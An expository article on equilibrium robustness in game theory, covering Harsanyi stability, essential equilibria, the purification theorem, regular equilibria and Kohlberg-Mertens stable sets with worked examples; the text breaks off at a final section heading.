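# Harsanyi stability: which equilibria survive small changes in players' payoffs

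## What does it mean for an equilibrium to survive small changes in payoffs?

In game theory, payoffs are numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Some equilibria are Harsanyi-stable, meaning that if any small random amounts are added to the payoffs, and each player sees only the amounts added to his own, the altered game still has an equilibrium close to the original one. The property is named after the economist John Harsanyi, who analysed such changes in 1973.

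Some tests related to Harsanyi's change the payoffs and let all the players see the changes, while others leave the payoffs alone and assume that players make mistakes. In most games, an equilibrium that passes one of these tests passes them all. The tests can give different results when payoffs contain ties, which are unavoidable in some important models. Examples include models of communication in which an informed person sends messages to someone who must then act, and the messages don't themselves affect payoffs.

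### Games and their equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, and assigns every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. In the standard set-up, which Manea (2017) describes in *Non-Cooperative Games*, all players know these payoffs, know that the others know them, and so on. A player may also choose a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and then cares about the expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

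Matching pennies shows why mixing is necessary. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. For any pair of pure choices, one player wants to switch, so the only equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time. Row is willing to mix because column's even mixture makes heads and tails equally good for row. Any player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the strategies he mixes over.

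A mixed equilibrium depends on an exact equality, but a small change in payoffs need not destroy it. If row's prize for a match on heads rises from 1 to 1 + ε, where ε is small, column's even mixture no longer leaves row indifferent. Row is indifferent when column plays heads with probability 2/(4 + ε), and row's own mixture stays at one half. The equilibrium has moved a little, so requiring exactly the same strategies would be too strict. "Survival" therefore has to mean that the changed game has an equilibrium *near* the old one.

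In the running example, row chooses T or B, column chooses L or R, and both get 1 at (T,L) and 0 everywhere else. This game has an equilibrium at (B,R) that some small changes in payoffs eliminate.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(T,L) is a strict equilibrium: each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. (B,R) is also an equilibrium. If column plays R, row gets 0 from either strategy, so switching to T gains nothing, and the same is true for column when row plays B. There are no other equilibria, because if row plays T with any positive probability, column strictly prefers L, and then row strictly prefers T.

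### Nearby games and essential equilibria

A game with two players and four outcomes has eight payoffs, so it can be represented as a point in eight-dimensional space. The distance between two games can be measured as the largest difference between corresponding payoffs, so a small change in payoffs moves a game to a nearby point. The handbook chapter *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) takes this view, treating all games with the same strategies as a finite-dimensional linear space. A property is generic if it holds everywhere in that space except on a closed set of measure zero, where the payoffs happen to satisfy some exact equation. The running example is such an exception because Row's payoffs at (T,R) and (B,R) are equal, as are Column's at (B,L) and (B,R). Eight payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never satisfy either equation.

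If the payoffs of a sequence of games converge, and an equilibrium chosen from each game also converges, then the limit profile is an equilibrium of the limit game. This property is called upper hemicontinuity. It holds because each player's equilibrium strategy earns at least as much as any other strategy in every game of the sequence, expected payoffs vary continuously with the payoffs and the probabilities, and weak inequalities carry over to the limit. It follows that every equilibrium of a game close enough to the limit game lies near an equilibrium of the limit game. Nash's theorem guarantees that each of these nearby games has at least one equilibrium.

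The converse fails. An equilibrium of a game need not be the limit of equilibria of nearby games, because the limit inequality may hold only as a tie. In the running example, B and T both give row 0, but in some games arbitrarily close by, T gives row slightly more.

W. T. Wu and J. H. Jiang formalized this idea in 1962 by defining essential equilibria. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024), in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, credit them with being the first to study small payoff perturbations in general games. An equilibrium is essential if for every positive distance δ, however small, there is a positive distance η such that every game within η of the original has an equilibrium within δ of the given one. This must hold whichever way the payoffs move.

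Strict equilibria of finite games survive. (T,L) stays exactly in place as long as every payoff changes by less than one half, because it takes that much to close the gap between 1 and 0. If players instead choose from a continuum, such as prices or quantities, a tiny ripple in a player's payoff function can change its slope, and the best choice depends on that slope. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) gives examples where an arbitrarily small ripple destroys any equilibrium. If a finite game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium also survives, because the equilibria of nearby games have nothing else to converge to. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) shows that, under the mild extra condition that every best reply has positive probability, players in all sufficiently close games use exactly the same set of pure strategies in equilibrium. Matching pennies is an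 example.

### The running example, perturbed

Now replace the zeros by small numbers. Let ε be the size of the perturbation, and let the letters give its direction.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | εa, εa′ |
| **B** | εb, εb′ | εc, εc′ |

Suppose c is greater than a, so that row does better at (B,R) than at (T,R), and c′ is greater than b′, so that column does better at (B,R) than at (B,L). Then each player's strategy in (B,R) is the unique best reply to the other's, so the equilibrium has become strict. A mixed equilibrium also appears close to it, in which column plays L with probability roughly ε(c − a) and row plays T with probability roughly ε(c′ − b′).

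Suppose instead that a is greater than c. Then T beats B whatever column does, by nearly 1 against L and by a sliver against R. Row plays T, column answers with L, and (T,L) is the only equilibrium left. If b′ is greater than c′, the same argument runs through column's choice of L. The four possible cases with strict inequalities are these:

| Row's better reply to R | Column's better reply to B | Equilibria for small ε |
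|---|---|---|
| B | R | (T,L), (B,R), and a mixed one close to (B,R) |
| B | L | (T,L) only |
| T | R | (T,L) only |
| T | L | (T,L) only |

(B,R) therefore survives in the first case and vanishes in the other three, with no equilibrium left near it. Each case covers a quarter of the directions. Reversing the sign of all of row's changes flips row's preference and leaves column's unchanged, and likewise for column, so the four cases have equal weight under any way of drawing directions that treats a change and its reverse as equally likely. Dán's 2025 lectures, *Computational Game Theory*, use the same game and lower both payoffs at (B,R) to −ε, which falls in the last row of the table.

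Generic games have an odd number of equilibria, as Harsanyi and others proved in the early 1970s, so the unperturbed example, which has two, is not generic. After a perturbation with strict inequalities it has one or three. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2023) describes the arithmetic behind this. Every connected piece of the equilibrium set has an integer fixed-point index. The indices of a game sum to +1, and a small enough perturbation does not change the total index near a piece. Since (T,L) has index +1, (B,R) has index 0. A generic perturbation must therefore produce either no equilibria near (B,R) or equilibria whose indices cancel, here the strict one at +1 and the mixed one at −1. A piece with a nonzero index cannot vanish under a small enough perturbation, but one with index 0 may.

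### Every perturbation, some perturbation, or an open set

(B,R) is not essential, because three quarters of the directions of payoff change destroy it. It does survive *some* perturbations, but nearly every equilibrium would pass that weaker test. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987) show in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* that every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is the limit of strict equilibria of nearby games, constructed by adding a little to every player's payoff at the equilibrium outcome. The weaker test therefore cannot discriminate among pure equilibria.

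A third standard, between these two, requires an equilibrium to survive an open set of perturbations. (B,R) meets it because the conditions c > a and c′ > b′ are strict, so they still hold if the direction of the perturbation shifts slightly. The favourable games therefore fill a solid wedge of payoff space whose tip is the original game. Because the original game is on the wedge's boundary, not inside it, (B,R) can meet this standard and still fail to be essential. Steg and colleagues adopt a requirement of this sort for communication games.

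A one-player decision problem shows that the open-set standard excludes some equilibria. Let the player choose between two actions that both pay 0, so that every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. A fifty-fifty mixture survives only if the perturbation leaves the two payoffs exactly equal, and the set of such perturbations has no interior. Each pure action survives when the perturbation favours it or preserves the tie, which covers half of the directions. No equilibrium of this problem is essential, but at least one of the two pure actions always survives, which is why Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens attached stability to sets of equilibria.

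The standard an equilibrium meets matters because nobody measures payoffs exactly. Doraszelski and Escobar (2009) point out in *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* that economists who estimate a game's payoffs from data recover them with error. If the equilibrium they compute is essential, the true game has an equilibrium close to it, provided the true payoffs are close enough to the estimates. If it is (B,R), the true game may have no equilibrium nearby, so a forecast or policy simulation based on it could describe behaviour that no equilibrium supports. Fudenberg and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which an analyst using an approximately correct model rejects an equilibrium as unreasonable when it is reasonable in the real game. Both cautions apply to (B,R). An analyst with no idea which way the payoffs err should not rely on it, but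 one who knows that both players have some slight reason to favour it, such as habit or a small saving in effort, has good grounds for keeping it.

### Public changes, private changes and mistakes

So far, the players have known the perturbed payoffs and only the analyst has been uncertain about them. If the players are instead uncertain about each other's payoffs, the same small perturbations can have a different effect. Suppose row's payoff at (B,R) is εx and column's is εy, where x and y are independent, lie between −1 and 1, and are each equally likely to be positive or negative. If both players see both x and y, (B,R) survives whenever both are positive, which happens a quarter of the time.

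Now let each player see only his own number. When x is negative, row does better with T whatever column does, so row plays T at least half the time. Column can't tell when this happens. From L column expects at least one half, from R at most ε, and so column plays L even when y is positive. Row, who can work this out, then plays T for every x. The equilibrium near (B,R) is gone for all draws, including those in which both players would have liked it slightly better. A private disturbance that always favoured B and R would preserve it, but Harsanyi's standard requires survival under every small private disturbance, and by that standard (B,R) is Harsanyi-fragile. (Harsanyi's own use for these disturbances was more constructive. They let one read a mixed equilibrium as the limit of pure choices, a reading known as purification.)

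Mistakes, by contrast, do not change the payoffs. A tremble is a small forced probability of playing each strategy by accident. Suppose each player slips to the other strategy with probability η. If the players intend (B,R), they reach (T,L) only when both slip, so each expects a payoff of η². If row intends T instead, they reach (T,L) when column slips and row does not, so row expects η(1 − η), which is larger as long as η is below one half. Whatever the sizes of the two players' trembles, column sometimes plays L, so T is strictly better than B for row and no equilibrium remains near (B,R).

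These trembles have the same effect as a payoff perturbation that raises the payoffs at (T,R) and (B,L) above those at (B,R), which is the last row of the table of four cases. Govindan and colleagues note that, in general, payoff perturbations can reproduce most strategy perturbations, so testing an equilibrium against payoff perturbations is usually stricter.

### When ties are not coincidences

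Wu and Jiang's theory includes the result that almost all finite games have only essential equilibria. Dán sketches a proof that identifies each game with a continuous map whose fixed points are the game's equilibria, then applies M. K. Fort's 1950 theorem on fixed points that survive changes in the map. The rarity of fragile equilibria is an obvious objection to taking them seriously. If they require a coincidence among payoffs, an analyst might reasonably assume that the coincidence is absent.

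That works when each entry in the payoff table can vary independently, but it fails when the structure of the game forces some entries to be equal. For example, suppose player 1 either ends the game with L or passes the move with R, after which player 2 picks U or D. If player 1 chooses L, player 2 never moves, so (L,U) and (L,D) lead to the same outcome and must have the same payoffs. Van Damme warns that the generic results may be of limited value for games with a sequence of moves, because the payoff table of any nontrivial game of this kind has many such ties.

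Whether an equilibrium survives then depends on which payoff changes are allowed. Fudenberg and colleagues consider an equilibrium (L,D) of this game in which player 1 stops because of a threat, D, that player 2 would not want to carry out. If any entry in the payoff table can change, a small bonus at (L,D) alone makes the equilibrium strict. No such bonus is possible if only the payoffs at the ends of the game tree can change, and then no nearby game has a strict equilibrium close to (L,D). They then allow a small probability that the payoffs are *very* different, and assume that player 1 knows the true payoffs but player 2 does not. The equilibrium now survives, because when player 2 sees the unexpected R, she may conclude that the unlikely payoffs are the true ones and that D is now her best choice.

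Cheap talk creates the same kind of persistent ties. Outcomes that differ only in the messages sent have the same payoffs by assumption, and if a perturbation made one message slightly more costly than another, the game would no longer be a cheap-talk game. Steg and colleagues therefore adapt Wu and Jiang's notion by allowing only perturbations that keep messages costless.

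## What did Harsanyi prove about private payoff disturbances?

Mixed equilibria look fragile even when the payoffs don't change. A player who mixes is indifferent between his strategies, so he could change the proportions or play either strategy all the time without lowering his expected payoff. Yet the equilibrium requires him to use the exact proportions that keep the other player indifferent. Van Damme asks why a player would want to do that. It is also hard to believe that people settle important decisions by tossing a coin.

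In 1973, Harsanyi reinterpreted the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy as his opponents' uncertainty about what he will do. Each player knows something about his own payoffs that the others don't, such as a slight liking for one option, and he does whatever is best for him given that knowledge, without randomizing. His opponents don't know what he knows, so they can only assign probabilities to his choices. Harsanyi proved, in what is now called the purification theorem, that in almost all finite games every equilibrium, mixed or pure, is a limit of equilibria in which players act this way, as the private differences in payoffs shrink to zero.

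### A worked example

In the game below, row wants to match column (T with L, B with R) and column wants to avoid a match, so at every pair of pure strategies one player wants to switch.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability of T and q the probability of L. Row expects 2q from T and 1 − q from B, which are equal when q = 1/3. Column expects 1 − p from L and p from R, which are equal when p = 1/2. The only equilibrium therefore has row playing T half the time and column playing L a third of the time. Each player's payoffs determine the other's probability, which makes the mixture puzzling as a description of deliberate choice.

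Now add εx to row's payoff from T and εy to column's payoff from L. The numbers x and y are independent draws from the uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1. Row alone sees x and column alone sees y, but both know how the draws work. Row prefers T when 2q + εx exceeds 1 − q, that is, when x is above the cutoff x\* = (1 − 3q)/ε. Column prefers L when y is above y\* = (2p − 1)/ε. A uniform draw on this interval exceeds a cutoff x\* with probability (1 − x\*)/2, so p = (1 − x\*)/2 and, likewise, q = (1 − y\*)/2. Substituting the cutoffs gives two linear equations:

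1 − 3q = ε(1 − 2p)

2p − 1 = ε(1 − 2q)

Their solution is p = 1/2 + ε/(6 + 4ε²) and q = (1 + ε²)/(3 + 2ε²), with cutoffs x\* = −ε/(3 + 2ε²) and y\* = 1/(3 + 2ε²).

| ε | Row plays T if x is above | Column plays L if y is above | Probability of T | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.357 |
| 0.1 | −0.033 | 0.331 | 0.517 | 0.334 |
| 0.01 | −0.003 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.333 |

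As ε shrinks, the probabilities approach 1/2 and 1/3. No player in the disturbed game randomizes or tries to keep another player indifferent. Row compares x with the cutoff and has a strict preference unless x equals the cutoff.

As ε shrinks to zero, the equilibrium probabilities must approach 1/2 for T and 1/3 for L, as in the original mixed equilibrium. If column played L with a probability above (1 + ε)/3, row would prefer T whatever the value of x. Column would then always play R, so L would have probability zero, a contradiction. The same reasoning excludes any probability below (1 − ε)/3. Column's probability must therefore lie within ε/3 of 1/3, and a parallel argument puts row's within ε/2 of 1/2. The argument uses only the size of the disturbances, so their distribution hardly matters. If x and y are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, row always has a small extra reason to play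 T and column to play L. The probabilities at ε = 0.1 are then about 0.534 and 0.318, and their limits are still 1/2 and 1/3.

### The model and the theorem

Harsanyi's general model, as van Damme presents it, starts from any finite game and a small number ε. Each player i privately observes a list of random numbers, one for each combination a of everyone's strategies. The players then choose simultaneously, and player i receives u_i(a) + εx_i(a), where u_i(a) is the original payoff and x_i(a) is the random number for the combination played. Harsanyi assumed that different players' lists are independent and that each list has a continuously differentiable density that is positive on a ball around zero and zero outside it. The disturbances are therefore bounded and can go in any direction, and no particular value has positive probability.

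Mixing disappears because the disturbances have a density. Whatever a player believes about the others, the probability that two of his strategies give him exactly the same expected payoff is zero. Because the disturbances are independent, a player's own draw gives him no information about what the others will do, so all his types (one for each draw) share the same beliefs.

Correlated draws can change the result. In 1982 Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal studied a version of matching pennies in which each player sees a signal that doesn't affect payoffs. The pair of signals is drawn uniformly from those in which player 1's signal is no larger than player 2's. In equilibrium, almost every type of each player must think the opponent equally likely to show heads or tails, and no pair of pure strategies makes that true. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found in 1993 that small but highly correlated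 noise about payoffs can select a single equilibrium, whereas small independent noise preserves all of them.

The example above breaks one of Harsanyi's assumptions. It adds the same number to both of row's payoffs from T and nothing to those from B, so the disturbances lie along a line and have no density on a ball. The result still holds, because *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (Govindan, Reny and Robson, 2003) replaces the density with a weaker condition. The new condition requires only that, for any mixture the others might play, a player has probability zero of expecting exactly equal disturbances from two of his own strategies. In the example, row would expect equal disturbances only if x were exactly zero.

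Harsanyi proved that the disturbed game has equilibria in pure strategies, and that every regular equilibrium of the original game is the limit of such equilibria as the disturbances vanish. An equilibrium is regular if the equations that define it satisfy a certain condition.

The same private disturbance can produce equilibria near several equilibria of the original game. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. This coordination game has two pure equilibria and a mixed one in which each player chooses B with probability 2/3. Now suppose each player's payoff from A also includes a private disturbance equal to ε times a uniform draw from −1 to 1. For small ε, the disturbed game has one equilibrium where everyone chooses A, one where everyone chooses B, and one where each player chooses B with probability (2 − ε)/(3 − 2ε), or about 0.679 at ε =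 0.1.

Equilibria of the disturbed game can approach the original equilibrium even if players still have to randomize. In the matching game, if x and y are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, the disturbed game has an equilibrium with p = (1 + ε)/2 and q = (1 + ε)/3, which approaches the original one as ε goes to 0. But column must randomize when y = 1, playing L with probability 2(1 + ε)/3, and row must randomize when x = −1. Because each draw has only two equally likely values, pure choices could produce only probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1. Whether an equilibrium survives small disturbances is therefore a separate question from whether the disturbances explain mixing, and the later literature on stability is mostly about survival.

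### Regular equilibria and the proof

In any equilibrium, each strategy is either unused or earns exactly the player's average payoff. Hence the probability of a strategy, multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average, is zero. Writing this down for every strategy gives a system of equations. One equation per player is redundant, since probabilities sum to one, and dropping it leaves as many equations as unknowns. For the matching game they are

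p(1 − p)(3q − 1) = 0

q(1 − q)(1 − 2p) = 0.

An equilibrium is regular if the Jacobian of this system has a nonzero determinant there. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each left-hand side changes with each probability. At p = 1/2 and q = 1/3, the first left-hand side changes at rate 0 with p and 3/4 with q, and the second changes at rate −4/9 with p and 0 with q. The determinant is 0 × 0 − (3/4)(−4/9) = 1/3, so the equilibrium is regular.

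The running example from the previous section, in which both players get 1 at (T,L) and 0 everywhere else, has one regular and one irregular equilibrium. Its equations are p(1 − p)q = 0 and q(1 − q)p = 0. At (T,L) the determinant is 1. At (B,R), where p = q = 0, all four rates are zero, so the determinant is also zero. Van Damme gives a quick way to spot irregular equilibria. Every regular equilibrium is quasi-strict, meaning that players use all their best replies with positive probability. (B,R) is not quasi-strict, because T is a best reply to R that row never uses.

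The implicit function theorem implies that a regular equilibrium survives small public changes in payoffs. If the determinant is nonzero, every game with payoffs close enough to the original has exactly one equilibrium near the old one, and that equilibrium moves continuously with the payoffs. A regular equilibrium is therefore essential. The remaining step is to extend this result to private changes, which can be done with the cutoff types in games with two strategies per player.

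When ε is small, the disturbed game has an equilibrium close to each mixed regular equilibrium of the original game. The proof starts with any pair of cutoffs, x for row and y for column, and considers the game in which both players are publicly known to have the payoffs of the types at those cutoffs. That game is within ε of the original, so it has one equilibrium near the original one, with probabilities p and q that vary continuously with x and y. The next step is to find the new cutoffs at which a fraction p of row's types play T and a fraction q of column's types play L. This defines a continuous map from pairs of cutoffs to pairs of cutoffs. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a square to itself has a fixed point, so some pair of cutoffs maps to itself. At that pair, the proportions of types playing T and L make the cutoff types indifferent, and the types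 on either side strictly prefer what they do, so the disturbed game is in equilibrium.

In the matching game, the procedure maps x to −εy and y to 1/3 + (2ε/3)x, and its fixed point is the pair of cutoffs found earlier. Strict equilibria don't need this argument, because for small enough ε every type has the same best reply. In games with more strategies, each player needs a vector of cutoffs instead of a single number. Govindan, Reny and Robson's proof takes six pages and also relies on regularity, which ensures that the system of equations still has a solution nearby after a small change.

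Harsanyi also proved that almost all finite games have only regular equilibria. He constructed a polynomial map between spaces of equal dimension such that any game with an irregular equilibrium is a critical value of the map, meaning that the map takes this value at a point where its Jacobian determinant is zero. By Sard's theorem, the critical values of a smooth map have measure zero, so the games with irregular equilibria do too. The purification theorem therefore applies to every equilibrium of almost all finite games.

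### Every disturbance or some disturbance

The theorem suggests a test that one can apply to any equilibrium, including those in the exceptional games. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, calls an equilibrium Harsanyi-stable if, for all bounded perturbations of the players' payoffs, the perturbed games have equilibria that converge to it as ε goes to zero. An equilibrium that fails is Harsanyi-fragile. (The "Harsanyi stable set" of coalition theory is a different idea, concerning which outcomes farsighted coalitions would leave in place.)

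This definition differs from Harsanyi's own condition in two ways. Harsanyi admitted only disturbances with a smooth density around zero, while Barton admits every bounded one, including lumpy draws and even constants, which amount to public changes in payoffs. Admitting more disturbances can only make the test harder to pass, but Barton notes that equilibria of generic finite games still pass it. Harsanyi also disturbed every player's payoffs, while Barton (2025), in *Robust Communication*, disturbs only the sender's. Barton renames the property Harsanyi-robust there and acknowledges in a footnote that Harsanyi's condition is stronger. The 2024 draft already concentrates on the sender, on the ground that disturbances to the receiver's payoffs are generically unproblematic. The narrower version is more informative for a negative result, since an equilibrium that fails when only one player's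 payoffs are disturbed also fails when everyone's can be.

A much weaker requirement is that the equilibrium survive *some* vanishing disturbance. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, call such an equilibrium purifiable. They reserve "Harsanyi purification" for the stronger requirement that the equilibrium survive every fixed distribution of disturbances, scaled down to zero.

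The one-player decision from the previous section, where both actions pay 0, shows the difference between purifiability and Harsanyi stability. Suppose a private disturbance favours the first action with probability 0.7. However small the disturbance is, the player takes the first action 70% of the time, so the 70–30 mixture is purifiable. Any other mixture can be purified by a disturbance with matching odds. No mixture is Harsanyi-stable, because a disturbance with different odds produces a different mixture. In the matching game, by contrast, the opponent's response determines the probabilities, so an analyst does not have to choose a particular disturbance to obtain the equilibrium mixture.

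The equilibrium (B,R) of the running example is Harsanyi-fragile, but it also counts as purifiable because a disturbance that always favours B and R preserves it.

In games with a sequence of moves, whether an equilibrium survives can depend on which disturbances are allowed, even if the equilibrium is very plausible. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) studies finite games with generic payoffs in which players observe all earlier moves, and adds independent shocks to each player's payoff at every end point. Without shocks, backward induction, which works out the best last move and then reasons back to the start, gives a unique solution. If nobody moves more than once along any path, that solution survives every sequence of vanishing shocks and is the only purifiable equilibrium. In the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether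 to stop or continue, it does not survive some sequences. When player 1 makes an unexpected first move, player 2 may infer that player 1 has an unusual shock, and so cannot count on the predicted move later, however small the shocks are. If each player's shocks all come from the same distribution, the backward-induction solution again survives every sequence. For every sequence of shocks, the equilibria that survive lead to the same outcome as backward induction.

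### Ties that payoff disturbances leave in place

Harsanyi's result that almost all games are regular does not guarantee regularity in games whose structure forces payoff ties. These include cheap-talk games and games in which a player's payoff today does not depend on what happened last year. A disturbance that preserves the structure also preserves the ties, and whether an equilibrium survives it depends on how much the equilibrium relies on them.

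Many equilibria of repeated games rely heavily on mixed strategies. Bhaskar and colleagues give an example in which an incumbent shop faces a new potential entrant in every period. An entrant gets 1 by staying out, 2 by entering if the incumbent accommodates, and 0 by entering if the incumbent fights. The incumbent gets 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −c if it fights, where c is positive. It discounts future payoffs by a factor δ per period, with δ close to 1. The incumbent remembers everything, but each entrant observes only the previous period. If the game were played just once, the entrant would enter and the incumbent would accommodate.

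When the game is repeated, there is an equilibrium in which no one ever enters. The incumbent would fight an entrant half the time, whatever had happened before, so an entrant expects a payoff of 1 whether he enters or not. Entrants stay out unless the incumbent accommodated someone in the previous period, in which case they enter with probability c/[δ(1 + c)]. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, this is about 0.56. This probability makes the incumbent indifferent between taking a loss to fight today and risking another entrant tomorrow.

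Suppose the incumbent now gets a small private payoff shock from fighting and each entrant gets one from staying out, with new independent draws every period. Tomorrow's entrant sees only what happens today, so the incumbent's expected future payoffs after fighting or accommodating today don't depend on what happened yesterday. For almost every shock he has a single best choice, which is therefore the same whatever happened yesterday. Today's entrant knows this and also has a single best choice for almost every shock, so he too ignores yesterday. Since entrants ignore the past, fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by c and deters nobody, so he accommodates and every entrant comes in. The deterrence equilibrium disappears under every disturbance of this kind, so it fails even the weak requirement that it survive at least one disturbance.

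Bhaskar and colleagues generalize this argument to games in which only one player moves at a time and everyone can observe past moves. If one player's behaviour depends on more than the last K periods, then some other player's must depend on more than the last K + 1, because otherwise the first player would have no strict reason to treat those pasts differently. Repeating this step shows that at least two players must condition on the indefinitely distant past. If at most one player can do that, the only purifiable equilibria are Markov, meaning that behaviour depends only on the current state of the game and the date.

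The result depends on entrants' limited memory. If entrants can also remember everything, an approximating equilibrium exists where their probability of entry varies slightly with the number of periods in a row that the incumbent has accommodated. An economist who doubts that real entrants keep such exact records has reason to doubt the deterrence equilibrium too.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma needs a different analysis because both players move at once, and each one's attention to the past can justify the other's. The equilibria in question are belief-free. Heller explains that this means each player's continuation strategy is a best reply to the opponent's at every private history, so a player need not work out what the opponent has seen. In the versions that Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki constructed in 2002, players mix with probabilities that depend only on the last period and keep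 the opponent indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) added independent private shocks in every period. It showed that none of these equilibria is purifiable, meaning the limit of equilibria of the disturbed game, if players in that game also remember only one period. If they have infinite memory, the completely mixed equilibria, which give every action positive probability after every history, are purifiable. Whether these equilibria survive therefore depends on the strategies allowed in the disturbed game as well as on the disturbance.

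The equilibrium in the shop example is irregular because it belongs to a continuum of equilibria, whereas a regular equilibrium has no other equilibrium in its immediate neighbourhood. The probability of entry after a peaceful or a fought period can take a range of values, not only zero, provided that the probability after accommodation is higher by c/[δ(1 + c)].

Doraszelski and Escobar extend Harsanyi's theorem to dynamic stochastic games, in which play is repeated and the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the next state, such as the firms' capacities in an industry. They consider Markov perfect equilibria, in which strategies depend only on the state and are optimal from every state onwards. If the value of future play is held fixed, the players face a one-shot game in each state, with payoffs equal to the current payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. The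 equilibrium conditions for all these games form a system of equations, and Doraszelski and Escobar call an equilibrium regular if the Jacobian of that system has full rank. When players ignore the future, this reduces to Harsanyi's definition.

The payoffs of the one-shot games depend on the equilibrium itself. But Doraszelski and Escobar show that the map from the original payoffs to these induced payoffs is linear and invertible, so the dynamics force no ties between them. Almost all of these dynamic games therefore have finitely many Markov perfect equilibria, all of them regular. Each is the limit of equilibria of games with small private payoff disturbances, by an argument that generalizes Govindan, Reny and Robson's. "Almost all" refers to the payoffs in each state, which cannot depend on the irrelevant past. The theorem therefore covers equilibria whose strategies ignore that past,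 but not the deterrence equilibrium, in which entrants react to it.

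## Why is Kohlberg-Mertens stability a property of sets?

A regular equilibrium has no other equilibria right next to it, but payoff ties often create a continuum of equilibria. Each equilibrium in the continuum may vanish under some small perturbation, even though every small perturbation leaves an equilibrium close to the continuum.

The simplest case is one player choosing between two actions that both pay 0. Suppose the player awards a prize to one of two others, who make no decisions, and picks the first with probability p. A small bonus for picking the first makes p = 1 the only equilibrium, and a small bonus for picking the second makes p = 0 the only one, so no single p is essential. The set of all values of p survives every perturbation, because the player always has a best choice, and that choice corresponds to some p.

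Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens concluded in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) that a theory of stable behaviour should select sets of equilibria.

### The definitions of 1986

A set of equilibria survives a class of perturbations if every sufficiently small perturbation in the class leaves the game with an equilibrium near some member of the set. The set of all equilibria passes this test trivially, so Kohlberg and Mertens looked for minimal sets, meaning closed sets that survive and contain no smaller closed set that also survives. They defined three kinds, which Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, set side by side:

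| Kind of set | What it survives |
|---|---|
| Hyperstable | Every small change in payoffs, in the game and in every equivalent game |
| Fully stable | Every slight restriction of the players' mixed strategies to polyhedra that exclude zero probabilities |
| Stable | Every small tremble |

Two games are equivalent if they differ only in redundant strategies. A pure strategy is redundant if some mixture of the player's other strategies gives every player the same payoffs. In the prize example, a button that tosses a fair coin to pick the recipient is redundant. But if pressing the button gives the player ε more than picking a recipient directly, the only equilibrium has p = 1/2. A biased coin can make any other value of p the only equilibrium in the same way, so the hyperstable set contains every value of p. If only the payoffs in the original game could change, the set would need to contain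 only the endpoints, p = 0 and p = 1.

For a player with three pure strategies, the mixed strategies form a triangle. A tremble replaces this triangle with a slightly smaller one of the same shape inside it. Full stability also allows other polygons that nearly fill the triangle, so it requires robustness to more perturbations than stability does.

Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every game has a component of equilibria that contains a hyperstable set. A component is a connected piece of the equilibrium set that is not part of a larger connected piece. To see why the result holds, we can picture each game as a point on a floor, with its equilibria above that point. The resulting surface may fold, and it is vertical where a game has a continuum of equilibria, but Kohlberg and Mertens showed that it is a stretched and bent copy of the floor, without tears or holes. Such a surface must cover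 the floor in every direction around a game, so at least one of the game's components must connect to equilibria of all nearby games. Other components may lie on the edge of a fold, with nearby equilibria on one side and none on the other.

### A tremble is a payoff change

A tremble gives each player a small number δ and a mixed strategy η that puts positive probability on every pure strategy. A player who intends to play s then plays s with probability 1 − δ and η with probability δ. In the running example, where both players get 1 at (T,L) and 0 everywhere else, let δ be 0.1 and η be an even mixture for both players. Each player then carries out his intention with probability 0.95 and plays the other strategy with probability 0.05. The expected payoff from a pair of intentions is the probability that the players end up at (T,L):

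| | Intends L | Intends R |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends T** | 0.9025, 0.9025 | 0.0475, 0.0475 |
| **Intends B** | 0.0475, 0.0475 | 0.0025, 0.0025 |

This is an ordinary game with the same strategies as the original and payoffs that differ by less than 0.1. In any finite game, the expected payoffs from each combination of intended strategies likewise approach the original payoffs as δ goes to zero. Since every small tremble amounts to a small change in payoffs, a set that survives all small payoff changes also survives all small trembles.

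The reverse does not hold, because trembles can produce only some payoff changes. The eight payoffs in the running example can vary independently, but a tremble is determined by only four numbers, the probabilities of playing each strategy by mistake. (B,R) survives none of the resulting changes, because under every tremble T is strictly better for row and L is strictly better for column. The only stable set is therefore {(T,L)}, although (B,R) survives an open set of payoff changes.

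### Trembles need sets too

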